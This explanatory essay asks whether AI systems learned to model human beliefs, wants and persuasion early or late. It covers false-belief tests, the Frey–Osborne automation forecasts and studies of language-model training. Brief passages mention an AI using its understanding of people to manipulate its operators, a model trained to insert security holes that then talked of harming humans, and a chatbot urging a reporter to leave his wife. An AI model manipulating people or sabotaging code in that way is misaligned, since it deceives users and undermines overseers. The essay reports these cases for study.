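# Did AI learn to model humans early or late, compared with its other abilities?

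## What it means to model a human, and when an ability counts as having arrived

A human model is whatever inside an AI system lets it predict what people believe, want, feel or will do. A chess program has almost none, because it searches for good moves and takes little account of who it is playing. A system that drafts a condolence letter or negotiates a price needs one in some form. For decades, many forecasters expected machines to acquire such models late, after they had mastered mathematics, engineering and other technical work. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, gave people their first good chance to check that expectation. Of those who have looked, some still think that understanding people comes late, others that it came early, and others that it has not fully arrived.

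The order matters because plans for keeping AI safe often depend on it. Suppose a laboratory wants a system that designs computer chips, and wants to protect its staff from manipulation by making sure the system knows nothing about people. This plan fails if the training that makes the system good at chip design has already made it good at understanding people. Another laboratory might count on the opposite order, with an AI able to explain what people value before any AI is strong enough to be dangerous.

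### Four abilities that go by one name

"Understanding people" usually covers four abilities. The first is inferring mental states, which means working out what someone believes, wants or feels. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and concludes that she wants something and thinks it is in there. The second is predicting behaviour, as when a shop forecasts that a customer who bought a printer in May will be back for ink in July. The third is persuasion, which means changing someone's attitudes, beliefs or actions, as when a canvasser changes a voter's mind about a school tax. The fourth is deception, which means getting someone to believe something false, as when a poker player bets high on a weak hand.

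Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with human cognition, lists theory of mind, persuasion and deception separately under social cognition.

A system could have one of these abilities and be poor at another, so each needs its own date of arrival. The shop needs only purchase records to forecast the ink sale, and a self-driving car can extrapolate a pedestrian's path without any account of where the pedestrian wants to go. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) treats that kind of forecasting as pattern recognition and says a machine theory of mind should also explain why people act as they do. Persuasion can also require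 little insight, since an advertiser can run twenty slogans and keep the one that sells. Deliberate deception is more demanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out that an agent that means to plant a false belief must grasp that others can hold false beliefs. Deception that isn't deliberate doesn't require this understanding, as when a stick insect fools birds.

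### Sally, Anne and the marble

The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, in which the test-taker predicts what someone with a mistaken belief will do. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised it in 1983, and two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave it its standard form. In their version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

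The correct answer is that Sally will look in the basket, but most three-year-olds say the box. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child followed the story.

Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If she had seen the marble being moved, a child could answer correctly by naming its actual location, without thinking about Sally. Bloom and German (2000) explain that predicting an action from a false belief is more robust evidence because it shows the child understands that the mental state, not the state of the world, causes the action. They add that the task is hard even for a child who knows that beliefs can be false, so failing it is weaker evidence than passing it.

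To answer "basket," the solver has to know that the marble is now in the box, keep a separate record of what Sally saw before she left, and answer from that record rather than from the marble's actual location. The solver also has to recognize that Sally wants her marble, because that is the only reason she goes to the basket. A test can require fewer of these steps. *Think Twice* (2023), a paper on language models, separates the question of where Sally believes the object is from the question of what she will do when she returns looking for it, and only the second question involves her desire.

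In another version of the story, Sally passes the window and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne does not notice her. Sally's belief is true again, so she will look in the box. Anne thinks Sally will look in the basket, because Anne supposes that Sally saw nothing. Where Anne thinks Sally will look is a second-order question, because it is about a belief about a belief. The original question was first-order. Answering the second-order question requires keeping track of three things: where the marble is, what Sally has seen, and what Anne knows of what Sally has seen.

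Children usually pass the first-order task at around four or five and need another one to three years for the second-order one. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017) studied the errors children make in between, in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*. In the window story, a child who answers "box" may be reporting either where the marble is or where Sally will look, so they used a version with a third hiding place. A sister moves her brother's chocolate from a drawer to a toy box, and he secretly sees her do it. Later, with both children out of the room, their mother moves it to the TV stand. The child is asked where the sister thinks her brother will look. "TV stand" is where the chocolate really is, "toy box" is where the brother believes it is, and "drawer", the right answer, is where the sister thinks he believes it is. Among 72 five- and six-year-olds,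 only 17% of answers were right. Of the wrong answers, 65% were "toy box" and 29% "TV stand", so most of the children who failed were modelling the brother's belief but not the sister's belief about it.

Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, built a test for machines out of stories like these, with four questions to each of three story types. In terms of the marble, the right answers are:

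| Question | Sally sees the move, and Anne knows it | Sally misses the move | Sally sees the move, but Anne does not know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the marble at the beginning? | basket | basket | basket |
| Where is it really? | box | box | box |
| Where will Sally look? | box | basket | box |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | box | basket | basket |

The grid shows that a single correct answer proves little. A program that always names the starting place gets the classic false-belief question right without representing Sally at all, but it gets the stories in which she sees the move wrong. All the networks that Nematzadeh and colleagues tried failed the test. Language models have since done far better on false-belief stories, but researchers dispute how much that proves.

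Understanding false belief is also only one part of theory of mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, North American and European children learn, in order, that people can want different things, believe different things, be ignorant of a fact, hold a false belief, and feel one emotion while showing another. Children in China, Japan and Singapore understand ignorance before differing beliefs. Deaf children of hearing parents, who miss much of the family's talk about thoughts and feelings, often reach these milestones only in adolescence. So even in humans, the parts of theory of mind develop at different times, and their order and timing vary with upbringing.

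### Answering well and acting well

Someone who can say where Sally will look can normally use that knowledge, for example to warn her. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that we shouldn't assume the same of language models. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is correctly answering questions about another's mind or next move, from functional theory of mind, which is acting well on that understanding.

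Their example is rock-paper-scissors, played for 100 rounds against an opponent who makes the same move every time. Against constant Rock, the thing to do is play Paper. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the measure of failure is the average regret per round,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^{*}-r_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $r_t$ is what the player scored in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ is what the best possible play would have scored. Perfect play has a regret of 0. Picking moves at random has an expected regret of 1. The largest base version of LLaMA-2, a model that Meta released in 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, and its regret was 0.97. It knew what was coming and played almost as if it did not. Had it simply made the winning reply to its own predictions, the regret would have been about 0.05.

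LLaMA-2 is long out of date, and we can't judge current systems by its score. The distinction between literal and functional theory of mind still matters for safety, because different safety arguments depend on different kinds. An AI needs literal theory of mind to tell us what people would think of some outcome. The fear that an AI will manipulate its operators concerns functional theory of mind, because the AI would have to use what it knows about people to manipulate them. A high score on a question-and-answer test is direct evidence only about the literal kind.

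### How good is good enough

An ability can arrive at three levels of skill. A system is at the average-adult level when it matches a typical adult at the task, at the expert level when it matches people who do the task for a living, and beyond the best experts when it outperforms every human. Published scales have finer divisions. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a popular one based on the share of people a system outperforms: more than 50% is "competent", 90% "expert", 99% "virtuoso", and everybody "superhuman".

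A machine's ranking depends on which people it is compared with. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives what is meant to be the same scale in percentiles of skilled adults. This is a much harder standard, because the median skilled chess player beats nearly everyone alive. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares machines with a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The forum post *Superhuman isn't well specified* shows how much the choice matters. CheXNet, a 2017 program that detects pneumonia, did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so the program ranks above 99% of humanity but above roughly 75% of radiologists.

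The distance between levels also varies from task to task. The research group AI Impacts estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to better than any human at chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). They took three years to go from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one at sorting photographs by what they show (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020). The level of the average adult is also harder to reach in some tasks than in others. Most adults can't do research mathematics, so a machine passes them almost as soon as it can do any, but they have practised reading other people's moods all their lives. It also isn't obvious who the experts at reading moods are, though they might be therapists or poker players.

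An invented case shows what this does to talk of "early" and "late". Two abilities, A and B, reach these levels in these years:

| | Average adult | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Ability A | year 3 | year 12 |
| Ability B | year 6 | year 8 |

In year 5 one observer reports that A came early, and in year 10 another reports that A came late. Both are right, because the first is comparing A with B at the level of the average adult and the second at the level of experts. If a third ability, C, reached the average adult's level in year 1, then A was already late compared with C in year 5. "Early" and "late" are therefore clear only when the report gives a level and a comparison ability. Plans that rely on the order in which abilities arrive must be specific in the same way. A plan that needs a system to be expert at B but still below average at A can't be carried out, because A passes the average adult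 five years before B reaches expert level. If a plan instead needs expert-level A as soon as B reaches that level, it will have to wait four years for A.

Even when the level is named, social abilities are harder to grade than chess, which has ratings. For persuasion, *Superhuman isn't well specified* lists several things a test would have to settle, including how far a view must shift, how firmly the person held it, whether they must act or only state a new opinion, and whether they know they are talking to a machine. A system might beat everyone at raising five-dollar donations but be very bad at getting people to join a monastery. Burnell and colleagues also find large gaps in the existing tests of social cognition. Any date for a social ability is therefore less certain than a date for mathematics.

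### How a language model is built

Most of the evidence on the question comes from language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, the model goes through a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right tokens more likely next time. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers then train it on examples of instructions and good responses. After that, people rate its answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more common. Developers later added reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which rewards answers that pass a program's check. A program can verify the solution to a math problem or run a piece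 of code, but it can't verify in the same way whether a letter of condolence consoled anyone. This training makes the model better at reasoning at length before it answers.

At any of these stages, a model may know what people want without caring, in the sense of being moved to bring it about, just as a con artist knows very well what the victim wants. Burnell and colleagues similarly distinguish a system's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do.

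## The older view: understanding people would come late

Until language models became good, nobody could settle the question by testing one, so forecasters had to argue from the machines of the day and from what makes human work difficult. Many concluded that reading and influencing people would be among the last things computers learned to do. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford economist Frey and machine-learning researcher Osborne estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 American occupations. The paper is best known for its estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk, but it also forecast which abilities would be automated first. Frey and Osborne wrote that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated, while persuading, for instance ..."

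They didn't define "soon" exactly. They thought the jobs at high risk might disappear within "a decade or two", and that jobs needing social intelligence were unlikely to disappear in that time, so the forecast runs to about 2033.

### How they ranked the jobs

Economists had usually divided work into routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, and non-routine tasks, which don't. They expected computers to take over only the routine tasks. Frey and Osborne thought this division was already out of date. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had given the left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something too complicated to reduce to rules. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Engineers had done this by collecting a great deal of data, without finding the rules for a left turn.

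So the two asked what would stay hard even with plenty of data. With the help of a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they settled on three bottlenecks. One was perception and manipulation, such as finding and picking up odd-shaped objects in a cluttered house. Another was creative intelligence, which they took to mean producing ideas that are new and valuable. The last was social intelligence, which people need for negotiation, persuasion and care.

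To see how much of each a job requires, they used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates occupations on hundreds of scales. They picked nine scales, four of which stood for social intelligence: social perceptiveness (noticing how others react and understanding why), negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. Originality and fine arts stood for creativity, and finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for the physical bottleneck.

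Next, they worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They read each occupation's description and gave it a 1 if a computer with enough data could do all of it, and a 0 if not. Cashiers, paralegals and taxi drivers got a 1, while clergy, chief executives and marriage therapists got a 0.

A statistical program (a Gaussian process classifier) then extended these judgements to the other 632 jobs. It works on the assumption that jobs with similar ratings deserve similar answers. From the nine ratings it computes a score $f$ for each job, and it turns the score into a probability by the formula

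$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}.$$

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of about 4.6 gives 99%. Here are some of the results, with the hand label where the researchers had given one:

| Occupation | Hand label | Probability of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage and family therapists | 0 | 1.4% |
| Chief executives | 0 | 1.5% |
| Lawyers | 0 | 3.5% |
| Mathematicians | none | 4.7% |
| Public relations specialists | none | 18% |
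| Heavy truck drivers | none | 79% |
| Insurance sales agents | none | 92% |
| Paralegals | 1 | 94% |
| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | 94% |
| Telemarketers | none | 99% |

Frey and Osborne tested the program behind these percentages by training it on half of the labelled jobs and having it judge the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one job that the researchers had labelled automatable and one that they hadn't, it rated the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels followed a pattern, but not that they were right, because the program had only the researchers' opinions to learn from. Its estimate could still contradict a label, as it did for waiters, because its designers treated each label as possibly mistaken.

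The choice of ratings raises a similar problem. Jobs at low risk average 48 for persuasion, and jobs at high risk average 32. But the researchers picked the persuasion scale because they already believed that persuasion was a bottleneck, and they presumably had the same belief in mind when they gave the therapists a 0. The program usefully applied their view of social skill consistently to 702 jobs, but its results are not independent evidence for that view.

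### What the forecast did and did not claim

Frey and Osborne did not expect machines to do mathematics early. They thought mathematicians were about as safe from automation as lawyers, because mathematicians have to come up with new principles and so need creative intelligence. In their ranking, machines acquire social skill after driving, clerical work and legal research, and at about the same time as original science.

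They suggested reading the ranking as a rough timeline with two waves. In the first, computers replace most workers in transport, office support and factories, and many in sales and services. Progress then slows while engineers struggle to automate jobs that need dexterity, such as repair work. The second wave depends on machines acquiring creative and social intelligence, and they declined to predict when that would happen.

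The forecast counted a job as automatable only if a computer could do every part of it, to a standard that an employer would accept from a professional. It is therefore mostly a forecast about what the previous section called the expert level. A program that writes letters as persuasive as a good lawyer's would not refute the 3.5% figure for lawyers, because lawyers also have to appear in court and calm down clients. The remark about persuading is easier to test because it concerns one ability rather than a whole profession, and researchers have since measured how well chatbots persuade.

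The program ranked telemarketers as the easiest of all 702 occupations to automate, even though they spend their days trying to talk strangers into buying things. Frey and Osborne explained that some sales jobs, such as telemarketer, cashier and rental clerk, involve dealing with people without needing much social intelligence. That is plausible for someone who reads a script over the phone, but less so for insurance agents, given a 92% chance of automation, or real estate brokers, given 97%, who have to work out what a nervous buyer wants and what might reassure them. If those jobs were about to be automated, so was quite a lot of persuasion. Frey and Osborne could reply that they meant only difficult persuasion would be hard to automate, such as a chief executive winning over a board, but they didn't say how to tell it from the easy kind.

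### Why social skill looked hard

The basic reason was that a program can learn from data only if there is a way to measure its success. Human experts translate United Nations documents into six languages, so Google could check its translation program by comparing the program's version of a page with theirs. The right answer in a conversation with a grieving widow is much harder to define, and in 2013 nobody had an obvious way to score a million such conversations.

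Much of what people know about dealing with each other is also tacit, meaning that they can't put it into words. Most adults can tell when a colleague's "I'm fine" means the opposite, but few could write instructions for doing so. Frey and Osborne thought chatbots were so poor because a program would need people's large stock of common sense to get by in human settings, and that common sense is "difficult to articulate".

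The chatbots were indeed poor. Frey and Osborne review their history in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, a reappraisal written ten years after their first paper. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT introduced ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. If someone told it about a friend's betrayal, it asked why they felt betrayed. Later programs competed in versions of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. The best-known success of the early 2010s was Eugene Goostman, a bot that fooled about a third of its judges by posing as a boy from Odessa with poor English, so that they would forgive its odd replies.

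This history mattered because typed conversation, which has no faces or voices, was supposed to be the easy version of the problem. In 2013 computers had trouble recognizing natural emotion as it happened, and even more trouble responding sensibly to it. After nearly fifty years of work, they still couldn't manage small talk by keyboard, so a machine that could conduct a negotiation seemed a long way off.

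In hindsight, this argument was weak because ELIZA could not learn. It followed rules that its programmer had written, so its failures showed how little of social life such rules can capture. They were much weaker evidence about a program that learns from text on its own. Frey and Osborne had made this point about driving, where learning from data succeeded after hand-written rules had failed. They didn't extend it to conversation, probably because they couldn't see what data would do for conversation what United Nations translations had done for machine translation.

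In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People tend to underrate skills that take them no effort. Moravec was writing about seeing and moving, but most people also sense the mood of a room without effort, so it was natural to expect that this would be hard for machines too.

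### The argument that language requires everything else

Another argument for this view was based on language. Computer scientists call a task AI-complete if they think it is as hard as building a machine with general human-level intelligence, and understanding ordinary language was a standard example.

In the sentence "Maria lent Joan her umbrella because she had a car," most readers take "she" to be Maria, who would stay dry without the umbrella. If "a car" is changed to "no car", "she" becomes Joan, who has to walk. The grammar is the same in both versions. To tell who "she" is, a reader has to know what cars and umbrellas are for and work out why one person would lend something to another.

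The argument generalizes from cases like this. People can talk about anything, so a machine that understood language as well as an adult would need an adult's knowledge of everything from rain to envy. It would also have to reason about unfamiliar situations. A machine that could do all this could already do most of what people do with their minds, so full understanding of language can't arrive much before general intelligence. At least some technical feats can come long before, since a chess program can beat every human without knowing about anything except chess.

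This is a good argument about full understanding, but it establishes much less about partial understanding. A program that resolves nineteen out of twenty umbrella sentences has not matched an adult, so the argument doesn't imply that it has general intelligence. It may still model people well enough to guess what a customer wants or to write a convincing begging letter. Anyone who used the AI-complete argument to conclude that machines would understand little about people until the very end had assumed that understanding comes all at once.

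The argument also doesn't give a date. It ties language to general intelligence, so a person who expected general intelligence soon should have expected language soon too. Some people did expect general intelligence soon. Frey and Osborne cite Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who is supposed to have said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. They mention this as a warning about how badly such forecasts go. After a few decades of failed forecasts, it was reasonable to be suspicious of anyone who promised a machine that understood people.

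### An English sentence and the fate of the Earth

The link between language and general intelligence also appeared in early debates about the dangers of AI. In 2010, some people were arguing online about Eliezer Yudkowsky's long-standing warning that a machine far more intelligent than humans could be catastrophic. One sceptic could imagine a machine someday understanding an English sentence, but thought a superintelligence that controls the Earth's destiny was on a completely different scale.

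Another participant replied that taking control of the Earth's future would be "only modestly harder" than understanding an English sentence, in the same sense that Einstein was only modestly smarter than George W. Bush. On this view, differences between people look large to us but are small on a scale that includes every possible mind, so a machine able to understand English would already have covered most of the distance. The participant also drew an analogy with chess. Sixty years earlier, someone might have accepted that a computer could play a legal game but refused to believe that it could beat several grandmasters at once, and getting from one to the other had taken only a few decades.

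Someone other than Yudkowsky wrote the line about the English sentence and mentions him as making a similar point. Yudkowsky endorsed the line, replying "Well said" and adding that he would have to try to remember it.

Others in the discussion saw the problem at once. One pointed out that a few decades earlier, people would have said just as readily that controlling the Earth was only modestly harder than playing good chess, which was almost certainly false. Chess had seemed to require general intelligence, but it turned out not to. The reply was that "understanding" means more than "playing", so the fair comparison is with a machine that can learn any board game and play it expertly without a programmer having built in the rules. This repeats the AI-complete argument, and it protects the claim by raising the standard for what counts as understanding a sentence.

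Language models can now explain almost any English sentence, and none of them controls the Earth. On the most natural reading, the sceptic was right that these two abilities are far apart. Defenders of the line have pointed out that the chess analogy allowed a few decades, which haven't yet passed. They are right about the dates, but a gap of several decades isn't "modest" in any sense that matters for planning, because it leaves a long period in which machines understand people fairly well but aren't yet strong enough to endanger everyone.

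The exchange is weak evidence that Yudkowsky expected AI to be ignorant of human values until very late, though some readers have taken it as proof. The participants were discussing how soon one ability would follow another, and he contributed two short sentences of praise.

### What surprised the experts

Surveys are a better guide to what the field as a whole believed than one reply in an old argument. *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 essay from Planned Obsolescence, reviews several. In one from 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach a long list of milestones. Their forecasts were reasonably good on average, but robotics and game-playing advanced more slowly than they had expected, and anything to do with language, including programming, advanced faster. For example, they thought AI would be able to write simple sorting programs in about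 2026, and it could do so in 2021.

Grace repeated the survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and the experts' predictions were less accurate than before. They expected AI to take years to write an essay for a high-school history class, or to answer factual questions with easily found answers better than an expert, but it did both within months.

The earlier survey is the better evidence that the order changed, because some abilities came early and others came late. But it doesn't directly show that understanding people came early. Writing a history essay takes some sense of what a teacher wants to read, but it is a poor test of social insight. The survey supports the claim that this understanding came early only if fluent language brings it.

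Forecasters also underestimated progress in areas unrelated to understanding people. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which forecasters with strong track records predicted AI scores on two difficult tests. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, the best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters predicted about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. On the other test, which covers many academic and professional subjects, they predicted 57% and the result was 68%. They therefore underestimated progress more in mathematics than in general knowledge. If language models gained nearly all their abilities sooner than people expected, then the early arrival of language is little evidence of whether it came before mathematics. To settle that, the two have to be compared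 directly, at the same level of skill.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who has written about minds and machines for decades, had thought it would take hundreds of years to get anything even remotely like a human mind. After watching programs learn to translate, answer hard questions and write poetry, he compared the prospect to a tsunami that would catch all of humanity off guard.

### Frey and Osborne ten years later

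In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne write that they had expected creative and social work to remain "safe havens" for people unless the technology made major leaps. One of their main reasons was that chatbots couldn't handle even basic text, which was no longer true by 2023.

They illustrate the change with jokes. The first paper had said that to make a subtle joke, a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and a way to measure how subtle the joke was. In 2013 this seemed to mean that it wouldn't happen soon. Ten years later they observe that both things exist. Language models learn from more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, and further training on human judgements steers them towards better answers. One user asked ChatGPT for a scene from the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which Jerry has to learn a sorting algorithm. When George says that even a monkey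 could learn it, Jerry answers that he's not a monkey, he's a comedian. In the same script, the audience laughs for no apparent reason when Elaine orders a chicken salad. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has learned what a sitcom sounds like without a deep understanding of humour.

They concede that, in text, chatbots can do many things that used to require human social intelligence. Software can analyse the speech of negotiators and estate agents and identify which phrases are most likely to persuade a customer. Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some of its suppliers. They expected the jobs of telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre workers to disappear.

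They present their 2013 prediction about telemarketers as correct, and in a way it was, but their reason for it has changed. In the first paper the job was easy to automate because it didn't need much social intelligence, whereas in the second it is because machines have acquired some. The second explanation implies that many more jobs are at risk, including some that were ranked as safe in 2013.

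Truck driving, meanwhile, was behind schedule. According to the 2023 reappraisal, self-driving vehicles operated mostly in orderly places such as harbours, mines and warehouses. By then AI was doing rather better at persuading by text than at driving a truck on an open road, the two abilities whose order the original forecast had predicted.

Frey and Osborne still think meeting in person is valuable. Language models don't have bodies, and they expect people who can hold a room's attention, build relationships and motivate others to do well precisely because everyone can get a machine to do the writing. They also still think long relationships matter. Amazon gives big brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and uses AI to bargain over contracts too small to be worth a person's time. When venture capitalists couldn't meet founders in person during the pandemic, they relied on people they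 had worked with before. Frey and Osborne conclude from such cases that, as a rule of thumb, the more transactional a relationship is, the easier it is to automate.

They based part of their case on the faults of models at the time. Chatbots made things up, and one had tried to persuade a New York Times reporter to leave his wife, so few companies would want to trust one with an important client. They also suspected that language models might be near their limit, because training data and money would run short. That guess was wrong, and models have improved enormously since.

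The point about presence and trust doesn't depend on the quality of the models and may well hold up, but it differs from the 2013 claim that machines couldn't do social tasks because they didn't understand people. In 2023 the obstacle is mostly that a machine isn't in the room and hasn't earned anyone's confidence, and neither is much evidence of how well it can predict what a person believes or wants. The reappraisal mentions research showing that some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicine, and suggests that trust built over time helps them. A machine might understand such a patient as well as the doctor does and still fail because the patient has known the doctor for ten years.

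## The view that it came early: predicting text means predicting people

Frey and Osborne couldn't see what data would teach a program to deal with people. Those who think AI learned to model people early answer that ordinary text already provided that data. People write letters, complaints, alibis and novels for reasons, and a program that learns to predict the next word has to pick up something about those reasons. Nobody needs to score its guesses by hand, because the text already contains the next word.

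### Why tracking beliefs helps to predict words

During pretraining, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The penalty for each guess depends on the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{penalty}=-\ln p.$$

In training, a language model receives a penalty that is zero if it was certain of the right token and grows as the probability it gave that token falls. Training lowers this penalty, and nothing in the penalty refers to people, so the model will learn to model people only if that improves its predictions.

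Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, use a story that shows how predicting text could require predicting what a person believes. David and Marta buy wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes home and "thinks the wine is in the". The next word is probably "garage". In another version, David watches Marta move the wine before he leaves, and the next word is probably "fridge". Both versions end with the same sentence and with the wine in the fridge, and they differ only in where David believes the wine is.

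Suppose one model ignores what David saw and gives each place 50%. Its loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, in either version. Another model keeps track of what David saw and gives 90% to the place where he believes the wine is, so its loss is only about 0.11 when the story goes as expected. Text is full of sentences in which somebody hopes, suspects or has forgotten something, and these reductions in loss add up. A fixed rule about people who leave the room won't capture all of them. For example, if Marta texts David about the fridge while he is at the shop, the likely word is "fridge" again.

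The next word also depends on the writer's aims. After "The room was", a hotel's advertisement is more likely to continue with "cosy" and a disappointed guest's review with "tiny". To guess well, a model has to work out from the earlier text who is writing and what they want the reader to do.

This is a good argument that pretraining rewards modeling people. But a model that has learned a few of storytellers' verbal habits may get most of the same improvement in prediction without representing David at all.

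The argument also doesn't show that AI learned to model people before it learned other abilities. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires understanding multiplication, and continuing a record of a chess game requires knowing the rules of chess. By the same reasoning, text prediction teaches arithmetic. To conclude that modeling people came first, we also have to assume that people appear in far more text than long multiplication does, and that a rough idea of someone's mood is enough to improve a prediction, while a rough idea of multiplication gets most of the digits wrong. These assumptions seem plausible.

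### What a model learns first

The developers of some open models publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved throughout training, so researchers can see when an ability appeared. Rivière and colleagues tested checkpoints from two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, on 192 passages built from 12 stories like the one about the wine. In half of the passages, the character saw the object move. Half of the passages ended with a phrase such as "David thinks the wine is in the", and the other half with one such as "David goes to get the wine from the". A model's answer counted as correct if it gave the right place a higher probability than the other place, so guessing scores 50%.

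Success took both a large model and a lot of text. The Pythia models, which trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens, stayed around chance even at 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, gained little from training on 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in the main stage of pretraining.

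The researchers also asked plain questions about each scene, such as where the object was at the end and who had moved it. The 13-billion-parameter model generally improved on these before it improved on questions about false beliefs. Grammar came earlier still, according to a parallel study of OLMo 2, *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026). A model that learns from text therefore seems to learn grammar first, then how to follow what happens in a scene, and then how to track what somebody wrongly believes about it.

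What it learned about belief was fragile. The table gives the share of passages in which the 13-billion model favoured the object's original place (the garage, in the wine story), averaged over pretraining:

| | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
|---|---|---|
| David was out, so "garage" is right | 68% | 30% |
| David watched, so "fridge" is right | 50% | 22% |

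David's absence raised the share by 18 points when the text said "thinks" and by 8 when it didn't, so the model responded to what he had seen. But the word "thinks" raised it by 38 points when he was out and 28 when he had watched. Writers seldom say that someone "thinks" the wine is in the fridge unless there is some doubt about it, so this is probably a verbal habit that a word predictor would learn. The averages include early checkpoints, when the model was doing badly. By the end of pretraining it scored slightly above chance on the hardest case, in which David is out and the text doesn't say "thinks", and later training improved that score markedly.

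The model also made mistakes about Marta. After "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it favored "garage", even though she had moved the wine herself. It could usually identify who had moved an object, but it was bad at identifying who had originally put it away, which it would presumably need to work out who knew what.

The study supports the mechanism better than it supports an early date. Sensitivity to belief did develop from text prediction, but it took vastly more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. Rivière and colleagues didn't test arithmetic at the same checkpoints, so their results can't show whether sensitivity to belief or arithmetic came first.

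### Authors and their characters

A model that predicts all kinds of text has to imitate all kinds of people. Marks and colleagues compare it to an author with an enormous cast of characters. In one example, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model after pretraining alone) continues a story about Linda, who asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job without knowing that he has wanted it for months. In the model's continuation, he writes her a lukewarm reference. To produce this, the model has to combine what Linda doesn't know with what her ex-colleague wants, and find a way for him to act on it without openly refusing her.

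In their view, the chatbot that people talk to is one more character. Pretraining teaches the model to simulate many personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They acknowledge that the idea predates their essay, and they collect evidence for it. When researchers trained a model to slip security holes into code, it also began to talk of harming humans. Nothing about code itself explains this, but a person who sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, and a model that infers what sort of character would write such code might conclude that the character is malicious. The wider malice didn't appear when the training examples explicitly requested insecure code, which fits this explanation, since someone who writes bad code on request is just following instructions.

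If this is right, inferences about character are involved in nearly everything a chatbot does, even tasks that have nothing to do with people. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is and whether a model might have aims of its own behind the Assistant. Their evidence also concerns characters more than real people. Novels and forum posts contain many villains who announce their plans, and a model could continue such text very well but still be wrong about what a real colleague would do. Testing this requires comparing the model's predictions with what real people did.

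### Forecasting experiments

Social scientists often test a message by showing it to one group, showing another group nothing, and comparing their answers to the same question. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 such survey experiments from the United States, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They described imaginary respondents to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and asked how each would answer after seeing each message. They used the difference between the simulated groups' answers as the model's forecast of the message's effect.

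The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. In another archive of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled experts. This was a demanding baseline, because pooling usually improves forecasts by partly cancelling individual errors. A model from 2023 was therefore already at expert level on one narrow kind of behavioural prediction.

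GPT-4 could have been reciting published results it had read in training. The researchers therefore looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted when the model's training data ended, and the correlations stayed high. This is about the best check possible without running new experiments.

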